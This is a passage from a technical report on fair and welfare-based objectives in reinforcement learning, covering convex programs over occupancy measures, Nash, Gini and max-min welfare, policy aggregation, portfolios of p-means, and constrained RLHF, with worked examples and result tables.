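and the minimum is at w = 1/g. Maximizing Nash welfare is therefore a game in which one player chooses a policy to make Σ_i (w_i g_i − 1 − log w_i) large and the other chooses the weights w_i to make it small. Once the weights are fixed, the first player faces an ordinary MDP.

Zahavy and colleagues use this form for any convex cost, or equivalently any concave utility, of the occupancy measure. In each round, the reward player sets a reward based on all earlier rounds, and the policy player responds. The output is the average of the policies' occupancy measures, which falls short of the optimum by at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. A player's regret is how much worse it did than the best single choice in hindsight. With standard algorithms, both average regrets shrink like 1/√K over K rounds.

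Different strategies for the two players give different known methods. A reward player that always picks the best reward for the average so far uses the gradient at that average. If the policy player best-responds, this is the Frank–Wolfe method with equal weight on every policy. For the van, equal shares of the three policies above give (11/24, 5/24), with a product of 0.095, better than the 0.083 reached by optimizing each share in turn. With constraints, a more cautious reward player updates the Lagrange multipliers, as in dual ascent.

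A cautious reward player also solves the max-min problem. It keeps one weight per stakeholder. After each round, it multiplies stakeholder i's weight by exp(−ηV_i), where V_i is the current policy's value to that stakeholder, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If values lie between 0 and 1 and the policy player always responds optimally, then for a suitable η the worst-off stakeholder's average value after K rounds is within √(ln n/(2K)) of the best possible, where n is the number of stakeholders. By this bound, about 3,500 rounds are enough for an error of 0.01 with two stakeholders, and about 11,500 with ten.

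The guarantees of Zahavy and colleagues assume that the rewards the game produces are bounded, and Nash welfare violates this assumption when someone's gain approaches zero. If the agent must learn each response from samples, their bounds on the number of samples needed for long-run averages grow like 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁴ in the error ε, depending on the algorithm the reward player uses. Halving the error then multiplies the bound by roughly eight or sixteen.

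### Improving a single policy

Policy gradient methods change the action probabilities directly, so there is no mixture to store. By the chain rule,

∂F/∂π(a | s) = ρ(s) · Q(s,a)

where ρ(s) is the time spent in s and Q(s,a) is the expected discounted total, without the factor 1 − γ, from taking a in s and then following the current policy. The reward in Q is the gradient of F at the current x, held fixed.

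For the coin-tossing van, staying in North is worth 14/3 and moving is worth 10/3. The van spends 3/4 of its time in North, so the derivative of the sum of logarithms with respect to p, the probability of staying in North, is 3/4 · (14/3 − 10/3) = 1. The derivative with respect to q, the probability of staying in South, is 7/3.

In general this reward depends on x, which is hard to estimate when there are many states. The variational policy gradient of Junyu Zhang and co-authors (2020) avoids estimating x by expressing the objective's policy gradient as the solution of a max-min problem in which an auxiliary reward function replaces the gradient of F. Solving this problem requires only the current policy's value and ordinary policy gradient under such rewards, both of which can be estimated from sample runs.

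### Hidden convexity

The first section showed that local search over action probabilities can get stuck. Gradient methods can still reach the global optimum under conditions that Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024) state in general form in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity*. The problem must be hidden convex, meaning that an invertible change of variables makes it convex, and two points at distance D in the original variables must be at least μ_c·D apart in the new ones, for some μ_c > 0. Here the original variables are the action probabilities and the new ones are the occupancy measures.

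To see why this is enough, let x belong to the current policy and x* to the best one. The mixture (1 − t)x + t·x* belongs to some policy, and concavity puts its F at least t(F* − F(x)) above F(x). The condition on μ_c guarantees that this policy differs from the current one by at most t‖x* − x‖/μ_c. A small change therefore improves the policy at a rate of at least

μ_c (F* − F(x)) / ‖x* − x‖,

which is zero only at the optimum.

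The argument fails if a policy never visits some state, because then no positive μ_c exists. This happened to the van that got stuck at "stay in North, and drive back if ever in South". Fatkhullin and colleagues give a simpler case, minimizing cos(x) for x between 0 and 2π. The change of variables u = cos(x/2) makes the problem convex, but μ_c is zero, and gradient descent started at x = 0 stays at that maximum. Cutting a small piece off each end of the interval makes μ_c positive and removes this difficulty.

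In an MDP, giving every state a positive starting probability is enough, since ρ(s) is then at least (1 − γ)μ(s). The guarantee can still be very weak. With 1,000 equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99, this lower bound is 10⁻⁵, and μ_c can be about as small. The sample bound of Fatkhullin and colleagues contains the factor 1/(μ_c⁴ε³), in which 1/μ_c⁴ would then be about 10²⁰. Hidden convexity rules out bad local optima, but the search can still be slow. They also cite a hidden convex function on which any descent method from a certain starting point needs exponentially many iterations in the number of variables to reduce the value by 75%.

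The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The van always starts in North, which violates the condition, yet gradient ascent on Nash welfare still works. The sum of logarithms always rises with q, so q goes to 1. With q = 1, the sum rises with p up to 2/3 and then falls. Gradient ascent with small steps therefore leads to the Nash policy from any starting policy that gives both towns something. The logarithm helps by keeping the van from abandoning South.

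According to Fatkhullin and colleagues, the 2020 analysis of gradient methods for such problems covered only exact gradients, and later work needed large batches of runs or a normalization that is hard to combine with constraints. Their method uses one noisy gradient per step and needs on the order of 1/ε³ steps. The number of steps falls to the order of 1/ε if the convex form is strongly convex, meaning it curves by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Welfare functions usually don't meet this condition, since many occupancy measures can give the same values.

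### What changes with neural networks

The argument for hidden convexity requires the policy for every mixture to be available, but a neural network of fixed size may be unable to represent some of these policies. Suppose a small network outputs the same probability of staying in both towns. Its attainable values form the blind driver's arc from the section on partial observation. The best product of values on that arc is about 0.079, compared with 0.125 over all policies, and the set of occupancy measures is no longer convex. Larger networks narrow the gap, but there is no general guarantee that training will reach the global optimum. Zahavy and colleagues do not claim that their approach is efficient with neural networks, only that similar guarantees might hold for a network with enough capacity.

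Estimation errors also matter more than with a fixed reward. Suppose South's true value is 1/8, and estimates from short batches of runs are 0.05 or 0.2 with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but the weights 1/V are 20 and 5, which average 12.5 instead of 8. If a batch contains no service to South, the weight is infinite. Practical remedies are to average the values over many batches or to add a small constant inside the logarithm, though the constant slightly changes the objective.

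Instead of keeping every network in a mixture, the operator can train a single network to imitate the mixture, which is known as distillation. The operator runs the stored policies in their proportions, pools the states and actions, weights those from day t by γ^t, and trains the network to predict the action from the state. In each state, the weighted frequency of each action then matches the probability that the policy recovered from x takes it. For the van after two rounds, a perfect imitator stays in North with probability 9/14 and in South with probability 3/4, and its values are (1/2, 1/6). If the imitation is imperfect, the problem of limited policy classes returns.

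### Guarantees with linear features

Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove guarantees for some large models. They assume that

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ M ψ(s′)

where φ and ψ are known feature vectors and M is an unknown matrix. The time spent in any state at one step then depends only on M, the policy, and the average of φ at the step before. The agent can estimate these without keeping a separate number for every state.

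In each iteration, the algorithm estimates M by regression, computes the gradient reward, adds a bonus for little-explored features, and raises the probability of actions with high estimated value. It outputs a random choice among the policies from all iterations, so this method also needs a mixture.

With fresh runs in every iteration, the method needs on the order of H⁸/ε⁴ runs for a horizon of H steps, ignoring other factors. Reusing old runs lowers this to H⁴/ε², though restricting the policies to a fixed class adds an error. At H = 20, the factor that depends on H falls from about 26 billion to 160,000. Another version doesn't assume ψ is known and stores estimates only for states that have appeared in the data.

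These results do not cover the welfare functions in this report. Lin and colleagues assume that the objective is a sum over steps, that its gradient is bounded, and that each entry of the gradient depends on a single entry of the occupancy measure. Nash welfare takes the logarithm of a total over all steps, so its gradient depends on every entry of the occupancy measure that earns a stakeholder reward, and it is unbounded as a stakeholder's total reward approaches zero. Lin and colleagues also let each gradient entry depend on a limited number of entries, but this doesn't help in general. An extension seems plausible, since a welfare gradient needs only one estimated value per stakeholder, but it would need a different proof.

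### Learning fair policies for many preferences

Most experiments on fair objectives use Gini welfare, often with the training method from 2020 described in the section on linear programs. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) train one network for many preferences by including the Gini weights in its input, so an operator can change the weights without retraining. They compare three versions: one that picks actions by Gini welfare, a second that also sees the rewards earned so far, and a third that adds random action choice to the second.

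The tests cover the otter and abalone problem, a 5 × 5 grid with three kinds of resources, and an online shop that advertises seven products. The baselines GPI-LS and Envelope learn sets of policies for linear weights. Across five training runs, the Gini versions had the highest Gini scores on all three problems. That is unsurprising, because the baselines do not maximize Gini welfare. A more informative measure is hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that the learned policies match or beat, counted from a fixed worst case:

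| Method | Species (10⁴) | Resources (10⁵) | Advertising (10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPI-LS | 2.82 ± 0.03 | 7.33 ± 0.19 | 10.44 ± 0.86 |
| Envelope | 2.35 ± 0.18 | 17.51 ± 3.73 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |
| Gini | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 10.45 ± 2.40 |
| Gini, with past rewards | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 10.51 ± 2.42 |
| Gini, with past rewards and random actions | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 24.40 ± 2.22 | 10.62 ± 2.45 |

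The last version leads in every column, but its lead is larger than the spread between runs only on the resource problem. Still, fairness did not visibly worsen the range of outcomes.

The paper argues that remembering past rewards makes policies fairer, but it proves only that such policies are at least as fair as stationary ones, which is true by definition. With discounting and a visible state, every policy has the same expected values as some stationary one. In the paper's example, the agent has already earned (10, 0) and must choose between a further (0, 10) and (5, 5). Maximizing welfare from that point on favours (5, 5), although (0, 10) gives a better total. But if every run arrives there with (10, 0), a stationary policy planned from the start also chooses (0, 10). The example shows the danger of solving the problem afresh along the way, as the van's operator did each morning. Past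 rewards may help in the experiments because the learning algorithm also chooses step by step.

### Adjusting a trained policy without retraining

Retraining for every new idea of fairness is expensive. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, leave a policy trained on the total reward unchanged and adjust its actions as it runs. A second, small network scores each action by its effect on Gini welfare, given the state and the rewards so far. The new probability of an action is proportional to

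π(a | s) · exp(λ · score)

where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The small network learns its scores from runs of the original policy with some random actions added. The score concerns the welfare of each run's realized totals, although the paper states its aim as the welfare of expected totals. The next section takes up that difference.

The researchers tested the method on three standard learning algorithms and three problems: the otters and abalone (20 training runs), a maze of four rooms with three kinds of resources (10 runs), and a field with four regrowing crops (5 runs). On the species problem, the adjusted policies had the lowest inequality and the highest minimum population. The other two problems gave a different picture. These are the results for PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm:

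| Problem | Policy | Total | Best-served objective | Worst-served objective | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | Original | 290.0 | 262.6 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| | Adjusted | 296.5 | 208.1 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| | Trained on Gini welfare | 280.1 | 146.0 | 57.05 | 0.29 |
| Crops | Original | 700.3 | 700.2 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| | Adjusted | 804.1 | 723.5 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| | Trained on Gini welfare | 483.1 | 203.5 | 52.12 | 0.28 |

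The inequality measure is a coefficient of variation, apparently scaled so that 1 means one objective gets everything. The adjustment lowered inequality on both problems, but the worst-served objective still got almost nothing, and one crop still supplied 90% of the harvest. The paper describes the adjusted policies as both fair and efficient, but that is hard to accept for the crop problem.

One likely reason is that the formula multiplies the original probabilities, so an action that the original policy never takes keeps a probability of zero. For example, a van trained on the total V_N + V_S always stays in North, and no value of λ would send it South. The adjusted policy also earned a higher total on the crops than the original policy, which had been trained to maximize that total. Training had therefore stopped well short of the optimum, and part of the gain may come from correcting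 a poor policy.

Training on Gini welfare was also unreliable. It raised the worst-served crop to 52 (standard deviation 28) with PPO, but left it at 0.00 with A2C and 0.05 with DQN. In the four rooms, A2C raised the worst-served resource to an average of only 2.8 (standard deviation 10.7), so most of its runs probably ended near zero.

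## Averaging over chance and comparing stakeholders' scales (2020s)

The convex programs for welfare apply the welfare function to each stakeholder's expected total reward, and they use the stakeholders' rewards on the scales given. Changing either choice can change which policy is optimal.

The section on constraints compared three policies for the van that share one occupancy measure and the values (1/2, 1/4). Any welfare function of expected totals scores them equally, but they differ on a single run:

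| Policy | Lowest expected total | Average of the lowest realized total |
|---|---|---|
| Stay one day, move on the second, then serve South | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Stay in North with probability 2/3 each day, then serve South | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Toss a coin once: stay in North for good, or go South for good | 1/4 | 0 |

The middle column shows ex-ante welfare, which is calculated from each stakeholder's expected return under the policy. The last column shows ex-post welfare, which is calculated for each realized outcome and then averaged.

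### Four orders of averaging

Hall and colleagues also account for time, so a planner has to sum over time, average over chance and apply a welfare function across stakeholders. The sum and the average can be swapped without changing the result, but a nonlinear welfare function can't be swapped with either, so the possible orders give four different criteria.

In their example, a controller assigns a task twice. Each time, either one of two agents does it alone at a cost of 10, or they split it at a cost of 8 each. Welfare is max-min, so the social cost is the larger of the two agents' costs:

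| Where the welfare function applies | Split both times | Agent 1, then agent 2 | Coin toss each time | One coin toss for the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected costs at each stage | 16 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Realized costs at each stage | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected total costs | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Realized total costs | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Splitting the task is best only under the criterion in the second row, which doesn't let a turn tomorrow or a fair chance today make up for bearing the cost now. The criterion in the last row penalizes tossing a new coin for each task because half of the time the same agent gets both tasks and bears a cost of 20. Every welfare program in the earlier sections uses the criterion in the third row.

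### Which criteria are programs over occupancy measures

With a fixed horizon, the unknowns are the frequencies x_t(s,a) at each stage t. Optimizing the welfare of realized costs at each stage is always a linear program, even if the welfare function is not convex, because the planner can compute the social cost of every state and action beforehand and use it as an ordinary reward. This objective is also the only one of the four that fits Bellman's equation unchanged. It is useless in the van example because at most one town gets service on any day, so the lowest reward is always zero and every policy ties.

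Optimizing the welfare of expected costs, at each stage or in total, is a convex program whenever the social cost function is convex, and a linear program in the utilitarian and max-min cases.

Welfare of realized totals, however, depends on which rewards occur together in the same run, and x does not record that. The policy may also need memory. If chance, rather than the controller, decides who does the first task in the example above, a controller that remembers the result can give the second task to the other agent, for a social cost of 10, while one that does not remember can do no better than 15.

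Hall and colleagues restore the linear program by adding each stakeholder's accumulated cost to the state and applying the social cost once, at the end. This makes the program much larger. With ten stakeholders, 20 days and at most one stakeholder served per day, each original state has about 30 million possible combinations of accumulated costs.

### A week of buses

Their simulation covers a transit operator with 13 buses. At baseline, six serve the city and three serve the suburb, which leaves four spares. City demand switches at random between moderate and high. A bus has a 2% chance of spending the next day in the workshop after a day in the city, and a 1% chance after a day in the suburb. A zone's benefit is the number of travellers times the reduction in their average wait. The first spare shortens the wait from 10 minutes to 7.5 in the suburb, but only from 5 to about 4.3 in the city,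 so sending it to the city brings more benefit only when the city has many more travellers.

Over seven days and 1,000 simulated runs, the utilitarian rule sent more spare buses to the city, whichever order of averaging the operator used. The max-min rule narrowed the gap between the zones, but how it did so depended on the order of averaging. Maximizing the welfare of realized daily outcomes equalized the zones every day, which gave the suburb more buses on the city's busiest days and left both zones with less over the week than they could have had. The two criteria based on expected outcomes favoured the city on busy days and compensated the suburb on moderate ones. They came close to equality in a typical week but left a large gap when demand was high every day, because there were no moderate days on which to compensate the suburb. Maximizing the welfare of realized totals took account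 of what each zone had already received and ended with a small gap in both kinds of week.

### One run or many

Computing the best policy for realized totals is hard even without random transitions. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove this by turning the division of indivisible items into an MDP. Each item is a state, and the agent visits the states in order, choosing who receives each item. Each person's realized total is then the value of the items they receive. Unless P = NP, there is some constant factor for which no efficient algorithm can always find a division whose Nash welfare is within that factor of the best. Randomizing does not help, since it only averages the welfare of different divisions.

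The difficulty disappears when welfare depends on expected totals, because a half chance of an item then counts as half of the item. The convex program for Nash welfare therefore applies again.

Fan and colleagues accept the extra difficulty because they do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run. They compare a lottery between (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a policy that always gives slightly less than (1/2, 1/2). The lottery has higher Nash welfare of expected totals, although each run leaves one stakeholder with nothing. Their learning method estimates a vector of future rewards for each state and action, adds the rewards already earned in the run, and picks the action whose sum has the highest welfare.

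Siddique and colleagues instead argue that only the welfare of expected returns, not expected welfare, can properly guarantee fair treatment, because the welfare function is nonlinear. This is too strong as a general claim, but one case supports it. When a single indivisible good must go to one of two people, the lowest realized total is always zero, so ex-post max-min welfare gives a fair coin toss the same score as always favouring the same person.

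*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* offers a practical rule, which is to use expected welfare when a single execution matters and welfare of expected totals when the policy runs many times. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, study the cases in between, where an operator runs a policy n times, pools the results and then applies a nonlinear objective. For the van that tosses a coin once per run, the lower of the two towns' pooled averages is, in expectation:

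| Runs | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower average | 0 | 0.125 | 0.231 | 0.250 |

After ten runs, the coin toss is almost as good as the ex-ante figure of 1/4, but this matters only if the same towns are present for all ten.

In general, Mutti and colleagues prove that planning for infinitely many runs costs at most

4LT · √(2S · ln(4T/δ) / n)

with probability 1 − δ, where T is the length of a run, S the number of states and L a bound on how steeply the objective changes with the frequencies. The useful part is the rate: four times as many runs halve the bound. Its size is very pessimistic. With two states, ten days, L = 1 and δ = 5%, the bound is about 207/√n, although such an objective cannot vary by more than 2, so it is uninformative below roughly 10,000 runs. Linear objectives with linear constraints have no such gap, so a promise about a stakeholder's expected value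 means the same thing for one run as for a thousand.

### Multiplying and shifting rewards

The other choice concerns units. Suppose South starts to count quarter-days of service, which multiplies its rewards by 4. Or suppose North adds to its reward the benefit of a regular bus that runs anyway, which raises it by 1/2 every day. Neither change affects what the van can do. These are the resulting optima, always in the original units:

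| Welfare function | Original | South's rewards × 4 | North's rewards + 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (1, 0) | (0, 1/2) | (1, 0) |
| Max-min | (1/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 1/6) | (0, 1/2) |
| Gini, weights 3/4 and 1/4 | (1/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 1/6) | (0, 1/2) |
| Nash, disagreement point fixed at (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/4) | (1/4, 3/8) |
| Nash, disagreement point recomputed | (1/2, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/4) |

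Multiplying a stakeholder's gain over the disagreement point by a positive constant does not change which policy maximizes Nash welfare, because it only multiplies the product of gains by that constant. Adding a constant to a stakeholder's rewards leaves the maximizing policy unchanged only if the disagreement point shifts by the same amount as the policy values. This happens automatically when the disagreement point is the value of a fallback policy instead of a fixed number.

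Hall and colleagues use the same idea to choose a welfare function. They start from three axioms: an outcome that is better for everyone ranks higher, the ranking of two outcomes depends only on their costs, and small changes in costs don't abruptly change the ranking. The comparisons the designer can justify then determine which functions remain. If gains are comparable across people but levels are not, only weighted sums remain. If both are comparable, the average plus an inequality term is allowed, and generalized Gini welfare with suitable weights has this form. If the designer can say only who is worse off, max-min remains, given an extra requirement that favours transfers to the worse-off. If no comparison is justified, the axioms allow only dictatorship, where one stakeholder decides everything. If the ranking may also depend on one benchmark outcome, the result is Nash welfare.

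Their running case is solar power. A grid cannot take all the electricity that households could feed in, and household i loses θ_i for each unit it must hold back. The operator does not know θ_i. If the benchmark is that nobody feeds in anything, household i gains θ_i x_i from feeding in x_i units, and the sum of the logarithms is

Σ log θ_i + Σ log x_i.

The first sum is constant, so the operator can choose the x_i without knowing any θ_i. The operator would need to know the θ_i to minimize the total loss or the largest loss.

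Another fix is to normalize each stakeholder's values so that their worst policy scores 0 and their best scores 1. Multiplying a stakeholder's original values by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, then has no effect on any welfare function. In the van example, normalizing doubles South's values. The max-min and Gini optima both move to (1/2, 1/4), and every point on the slanted edge gets the same utilitarian score.

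However, normalizing breaks the second axiom. In an example by Hall and colleagues, two agents have costs of (2, 4) under option x, (4, 2) under y and (3, 3) under z. Dividing each agent's cost by its range and adding gives x and y a score of 3 each. If the costs under z change to (1, 8), x scores 4/3 and y scores 5/3, so x is preferred for its lower score even though the costs under x and y are unchanged. An agent could exploit this by misreporting its costs for an option that nobody intends to use.

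### Ranking policies by volume

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) study how an AI system should act for many people with different reward functions, without comparing their rewards. They note that watching someone act optimally can reveal their rewards only up to scaling and shifts, which is enough to determine how that person ranks policies. Voting rules need only these rankings, but an MDP has too many policies to list.

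Their solution uses volume in the occupancy polytope instead. A stakeholder's rank for a policy is the share of the polytope's volume that gives them no more expected return than this policy does. Multiplying a stakeholder's rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves these shares unchanged.

For the van, the polytope is a flat triangle, and the triangle of attainable values has the same proportions of area. The policies that give North more than V_N form a smaller copy of it, scaled by 1 − V_N, so the shares are

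F_N = 1 − (1 − V_N)² and F_S = 1 − (1 − 2V_S)².

A policy is q-quantile fair if every stakeholder likes it at least as much as a fraction q of all policies. For the towns here, the largest possible q is 3/4, at (1/2, 1/4).

Alamdari and colleagues prove that a policy with q of at least 1/e, or about 37%, exists for any number of stakeholders. The proof uses the centroid, the average of all points in the polytope. A theorem that Branko Grünbaum published in 1960 shows that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body in d dimensions leaves at least (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume on each side, which is always above 1/e. For each stakeholder, the policies exactly as good as the centroid form such a cut, so at least that share of policies lies on the worse side.

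The bound is tight, though the example meant to show this needs a change of sign. The example has one state, and each stakeholder earns 1 from a different action. Choosing all actions equally often gives everyone a share of about 63% when there are many actions, well above 37%. If each stakeholder instead loses 1 from a different action, some stakeholder's action is chosen at least as often as the average action, and that stakeholder's share is at most about 37%.

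The centroid doesn't depend on stakeholders' preferences, so the operator should look for a policy with a higher q. For a given q, binary search finds the value each stakeholder needs, using repeated estimates of the polytope's volume. These values become lower bounds, and a linear program checks whether one policy can meet them all. A second binary search finds the largest feasible q, and a final program picks the policy with the highest total value among those that reach it.

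They also adapt the proportional veto core, an idea from voting theory in which a group with a given share of the voters can block the same share of the options. Their procedure, which comes from work on federated learning, lets each of n stakeholders in turn delete about 1/n of the volume. With two towns, the result depends heavily on who deletes first. The van ends up near (0.29, 0.35) if North does and near (0.71, 0.15) if South does.

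Volume has its own weakness because it depends on how the operator writes the model. Suppose two equally good roads lead from North to South and the model lists them as separate actions. The attainable values stay the same, but the polytope gains a dimension, and policies with more driving now take up more volume. North's share becomes 1 − (1 − V_N)³, and the fairest policy by this measure moves from (1/2, 1/4) to about (0.41, 0.29). Normalized max-min and Nash welfare would not change.

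### Voting over policies

Under plurality, the winner is the policy that is optimal for the most stakeholders. For the van, "always stay" and "go South and stay" get one vote each. In general, finding the winner is NP-hard, and so is finding a policy with at least 1/n^(1/2 − ε) of the winner's votes, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2. Alamdari and colleagues again prove this using independent sets in a network. Each node is a stakeholder, each link is a state, and the action in that state picks one end of the link. A stakeholder is fully satisfied only if the policy picks their node at every one of its links. Two stakeholders whose nodes are linked cannot both be satisfied, so the voters for any policy form an independent set.

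Approval voting counts the stakeholders whose share F_i is at least some threshold α. Maximizing this count is easy for α below 1/e, since some policy satisfies everyone, and NP-hard for α above 7/8. In the hardness proof, each stakeholder's value is the sum of two action probabilities. A sum in the top eighth of the volume exceeds 3/2, so both probabilities must exceed 1/2, and the policy can be read as a list of true-or-false choices. These results do not settle how hard the problem is for α between 1/e and 7/8.

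Integer programs handle both rules in practice. Each stakeholder gets one variable a_i that must be 0 or 1, and the program is

maximize Σ_i a_i subject to V_i ≥ a_i · F_i⁻¹(α),

with x in the occupancy polytope and values normalized to start at zero. Setting a_i = 1 turns the stakeholder's approval into a promise, and setting it to 0 drops the promise. There is only one whole-number variable per stakeholder, however many states the model has.

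The Borda count, which in ordinary elections awards points by rank, becomes the sum of the shares F_i. Each F_i is convex up to a turning point and concave after it, so the sum is concave only if everyone's value is past the turning point. In that case a convex program can find the best policy, and otherwise an integer program approximates it. Whether the Borda problem is NP-hard is an open question. A q-quantile fair policy has at least q times the best Borda score, because no share can exceed 1.

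### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on five warehouses, each of which is normal, risky or has an incident, for 243 states in all. An inspector can visit one warehouse a day. Each stakeholder cares about certain warehouses and loses between 100 and 250 for an unattended incident there, times a personal factor that ranges from 0.25 up to the number of stakeholders. These are averages over ten random instances:

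| Rule | Five stakeholders: Gini index | Nash | Ten stakeholders: Gini index | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Highest quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

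The Gini index is zero under perfect equality, and the Nash column is the geometric mean of the stakeholders' values. The rules based on volume do much better on both measures. But both measures use normalized returns, whereas the leximin and utilitarian rules maximized raw returns, which the experiment had deliberately distorted with the random personal factors. The experiment therefore shows that ignoring differences of scale worsens results, but not that volumes are the best remedy, because it includes neither leximin on normalized returns nor Nash welfare. Maximizing Nash welfare, measured from each stakeholder's worst value, would by definition give the highest geometric mean on each instance. With ten stakeholders, the highest-quantile rule is the most equal but has a slightly lower geometric mean than Borda.

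Each rule took less than ten minutes to compute. Estimating the shares took longer, up to two hours per instance for 500,000 random policies. Alamdari and colleagues say that handling more than thousands of states, actions and stakeholders will require better algorithms. They also expect that stakeholders could gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can in ordinary elections.

### A few policies for many welfare functions

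An operator who cannot settle on a welfare function could compute a small set of policies and let the stakeholders discuss those. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* does this for the generalized p-means,

( (V_1^p + … + V_n^p) / n )^(1/p),

for p from −∞ to 1. The ends of this range are max-min welfare and the average, and Nash welfare is the limit at p = 0. For finite p, maximizing a p-mean gives the same policy as α-fairness with α = 1 − p. A portfolio has quality c if, for every p, one of its policies reaches at least a share c of the best possible p-mean.

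For the van, the Nash policy alone is a portfolio of quality 0.75. At p = 1, its average value is 3/8 and the best possible is 1/2. At p = −∞, its lowest value is 1/4 and the best possible is 1/3. Both ratios are 0.75, and the ratio is higher for every p in between.

The general algorithm works upwards from a very negative p. For p below zero, a p-mean exceeds the lowest value by at most a factor n^(1/|p|), so the best policy at

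p = −ln n / ln(1/c)

already has quality c for everything below. With 12 stakeholders and c = 0.9, the starting point is about −23.6. The algorithm then searches for the next p at which it needs a new policy. This is simple to check because a policy's p-mean never falls as p rises. If its score at the lower end of an interval is at least c times the best score at the upper end, it is good enough throughout.

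After the first policy, the best score must rise by a factor of at least 1/√c before each new policy is added. The total rise cannot exceed κ, the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest, so the portfolio has at most about 1 + 2 ln κ / ln(1/c) policies. For κ = 100 and c = 0.9, the limit is 88 policies, regardless of the number of stakeholders. The guarantee holds for both orders of averaging, but it requires every reward to be positive, so it does not apply to the van.

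The experiments needed far fewer policies. They used a simulated disaster with 12 groups of neighbourhoods, a taxi with four routes, and health workers' calls to mothers in India, based on data from the organization ARMMAN:

| Task | Policies | Quality | Same number of random policies | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief | 1 | 0.706 | 0.534 | 2 |
| | 2 | 0.904 | 0.568 | 9 |
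| | 4 | 0.998 | 0.609 | 43 |
| Health calls | 1 | 0.924 | 0.479 | 2 |
| | 2 | 0.982 | 0.545 | 7 |
| | 7 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 69 |
| Taxi | 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 17 |
| | 3 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 44 |
| | 10 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 144 |

A heuristic that needs less computation, solving one problem per policy and always splitting the interval that looks worst, reached 0.921 on the disaster task with two policies but did no better with five. All these figures compare a portfolio with the best of a finite set of policies trained beforehand, so they don't measure how far that set falls short of the true optimum.

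A portfolio still depends on the units of each stakeholder's rewards, because multiplying one stakeholder's rewards can change the optimal policy for every p-mean except Nash welfare. The 1/n guarantee from the section on Nash welfare still holds after such rescaling. When gains are measured from zero, it implies that the Nash policy reaches at least 1/n of the best p-mean for every p. That is half for two towns but only a twelfth for 12 groups of neighbourhoods.

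## Use on AI systems: language-model training and proposals for verified policies (2020s)

People affected by a language model's response may disagree about what a good response is. Developers usually adjust language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training raises the language model's expected reward.

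### Choosing a distribution over whole responses

In the simplest case of the occupancy program, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the process ends after one step. The flow constraints then require only that the frequencies of the responses to each prompt sum to the prompt's frequency, so the occupancy measure is the response distribution weighted by prompt frequency.

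Training normally includes a penalty for leaving the original model. With a limit on harm, as in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the problem is

maximize E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[c] ≤ τ

where r scores helpfulness, c scores harmfulness, π_ref is the original model and KL is the expected value of log(π/π_ref) under π. The expectations are linear in the response distribution and KL is strictly convex, so this is a convex program with one optimum. For a given multiplier λ on harm, setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

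π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp( (r(s,a) − λ c(s,a)) / β ).

Suppose the van's operator asks a language model for a plan, and the original model suggests "always stay", "go South and stay" and "move every day" equally often. South is promised 1/4, so the second plan needs probability 1/2:

| Penalty β | Always stay | Go South and stay | Move every day | λ on South's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.5 | 0.134 | 2.63 |
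| 0.2 | 0.497 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 2.003 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

Under a strong penalty, the policy still gives the useless third plan some probability because the original model did. But like the other strictly convex penalties described earlier, this one makes the right multiplier determine the policy, so dual ascent with small steps settles instead of alternating. At β = 0.2, increasing λ from 1.9 to 2.1 raises South's value only from 0.218 to 0.280.

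Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which in principle can reproduce any probability distribution over whole responses. The probability of the next token is the total probability of the responses that begin with the text so far plus that token, divided by the probability of the text so far. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, too many to compute each probability directly, so developers train a neural network to approximate the solution.

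### A multiplier on harmlessness

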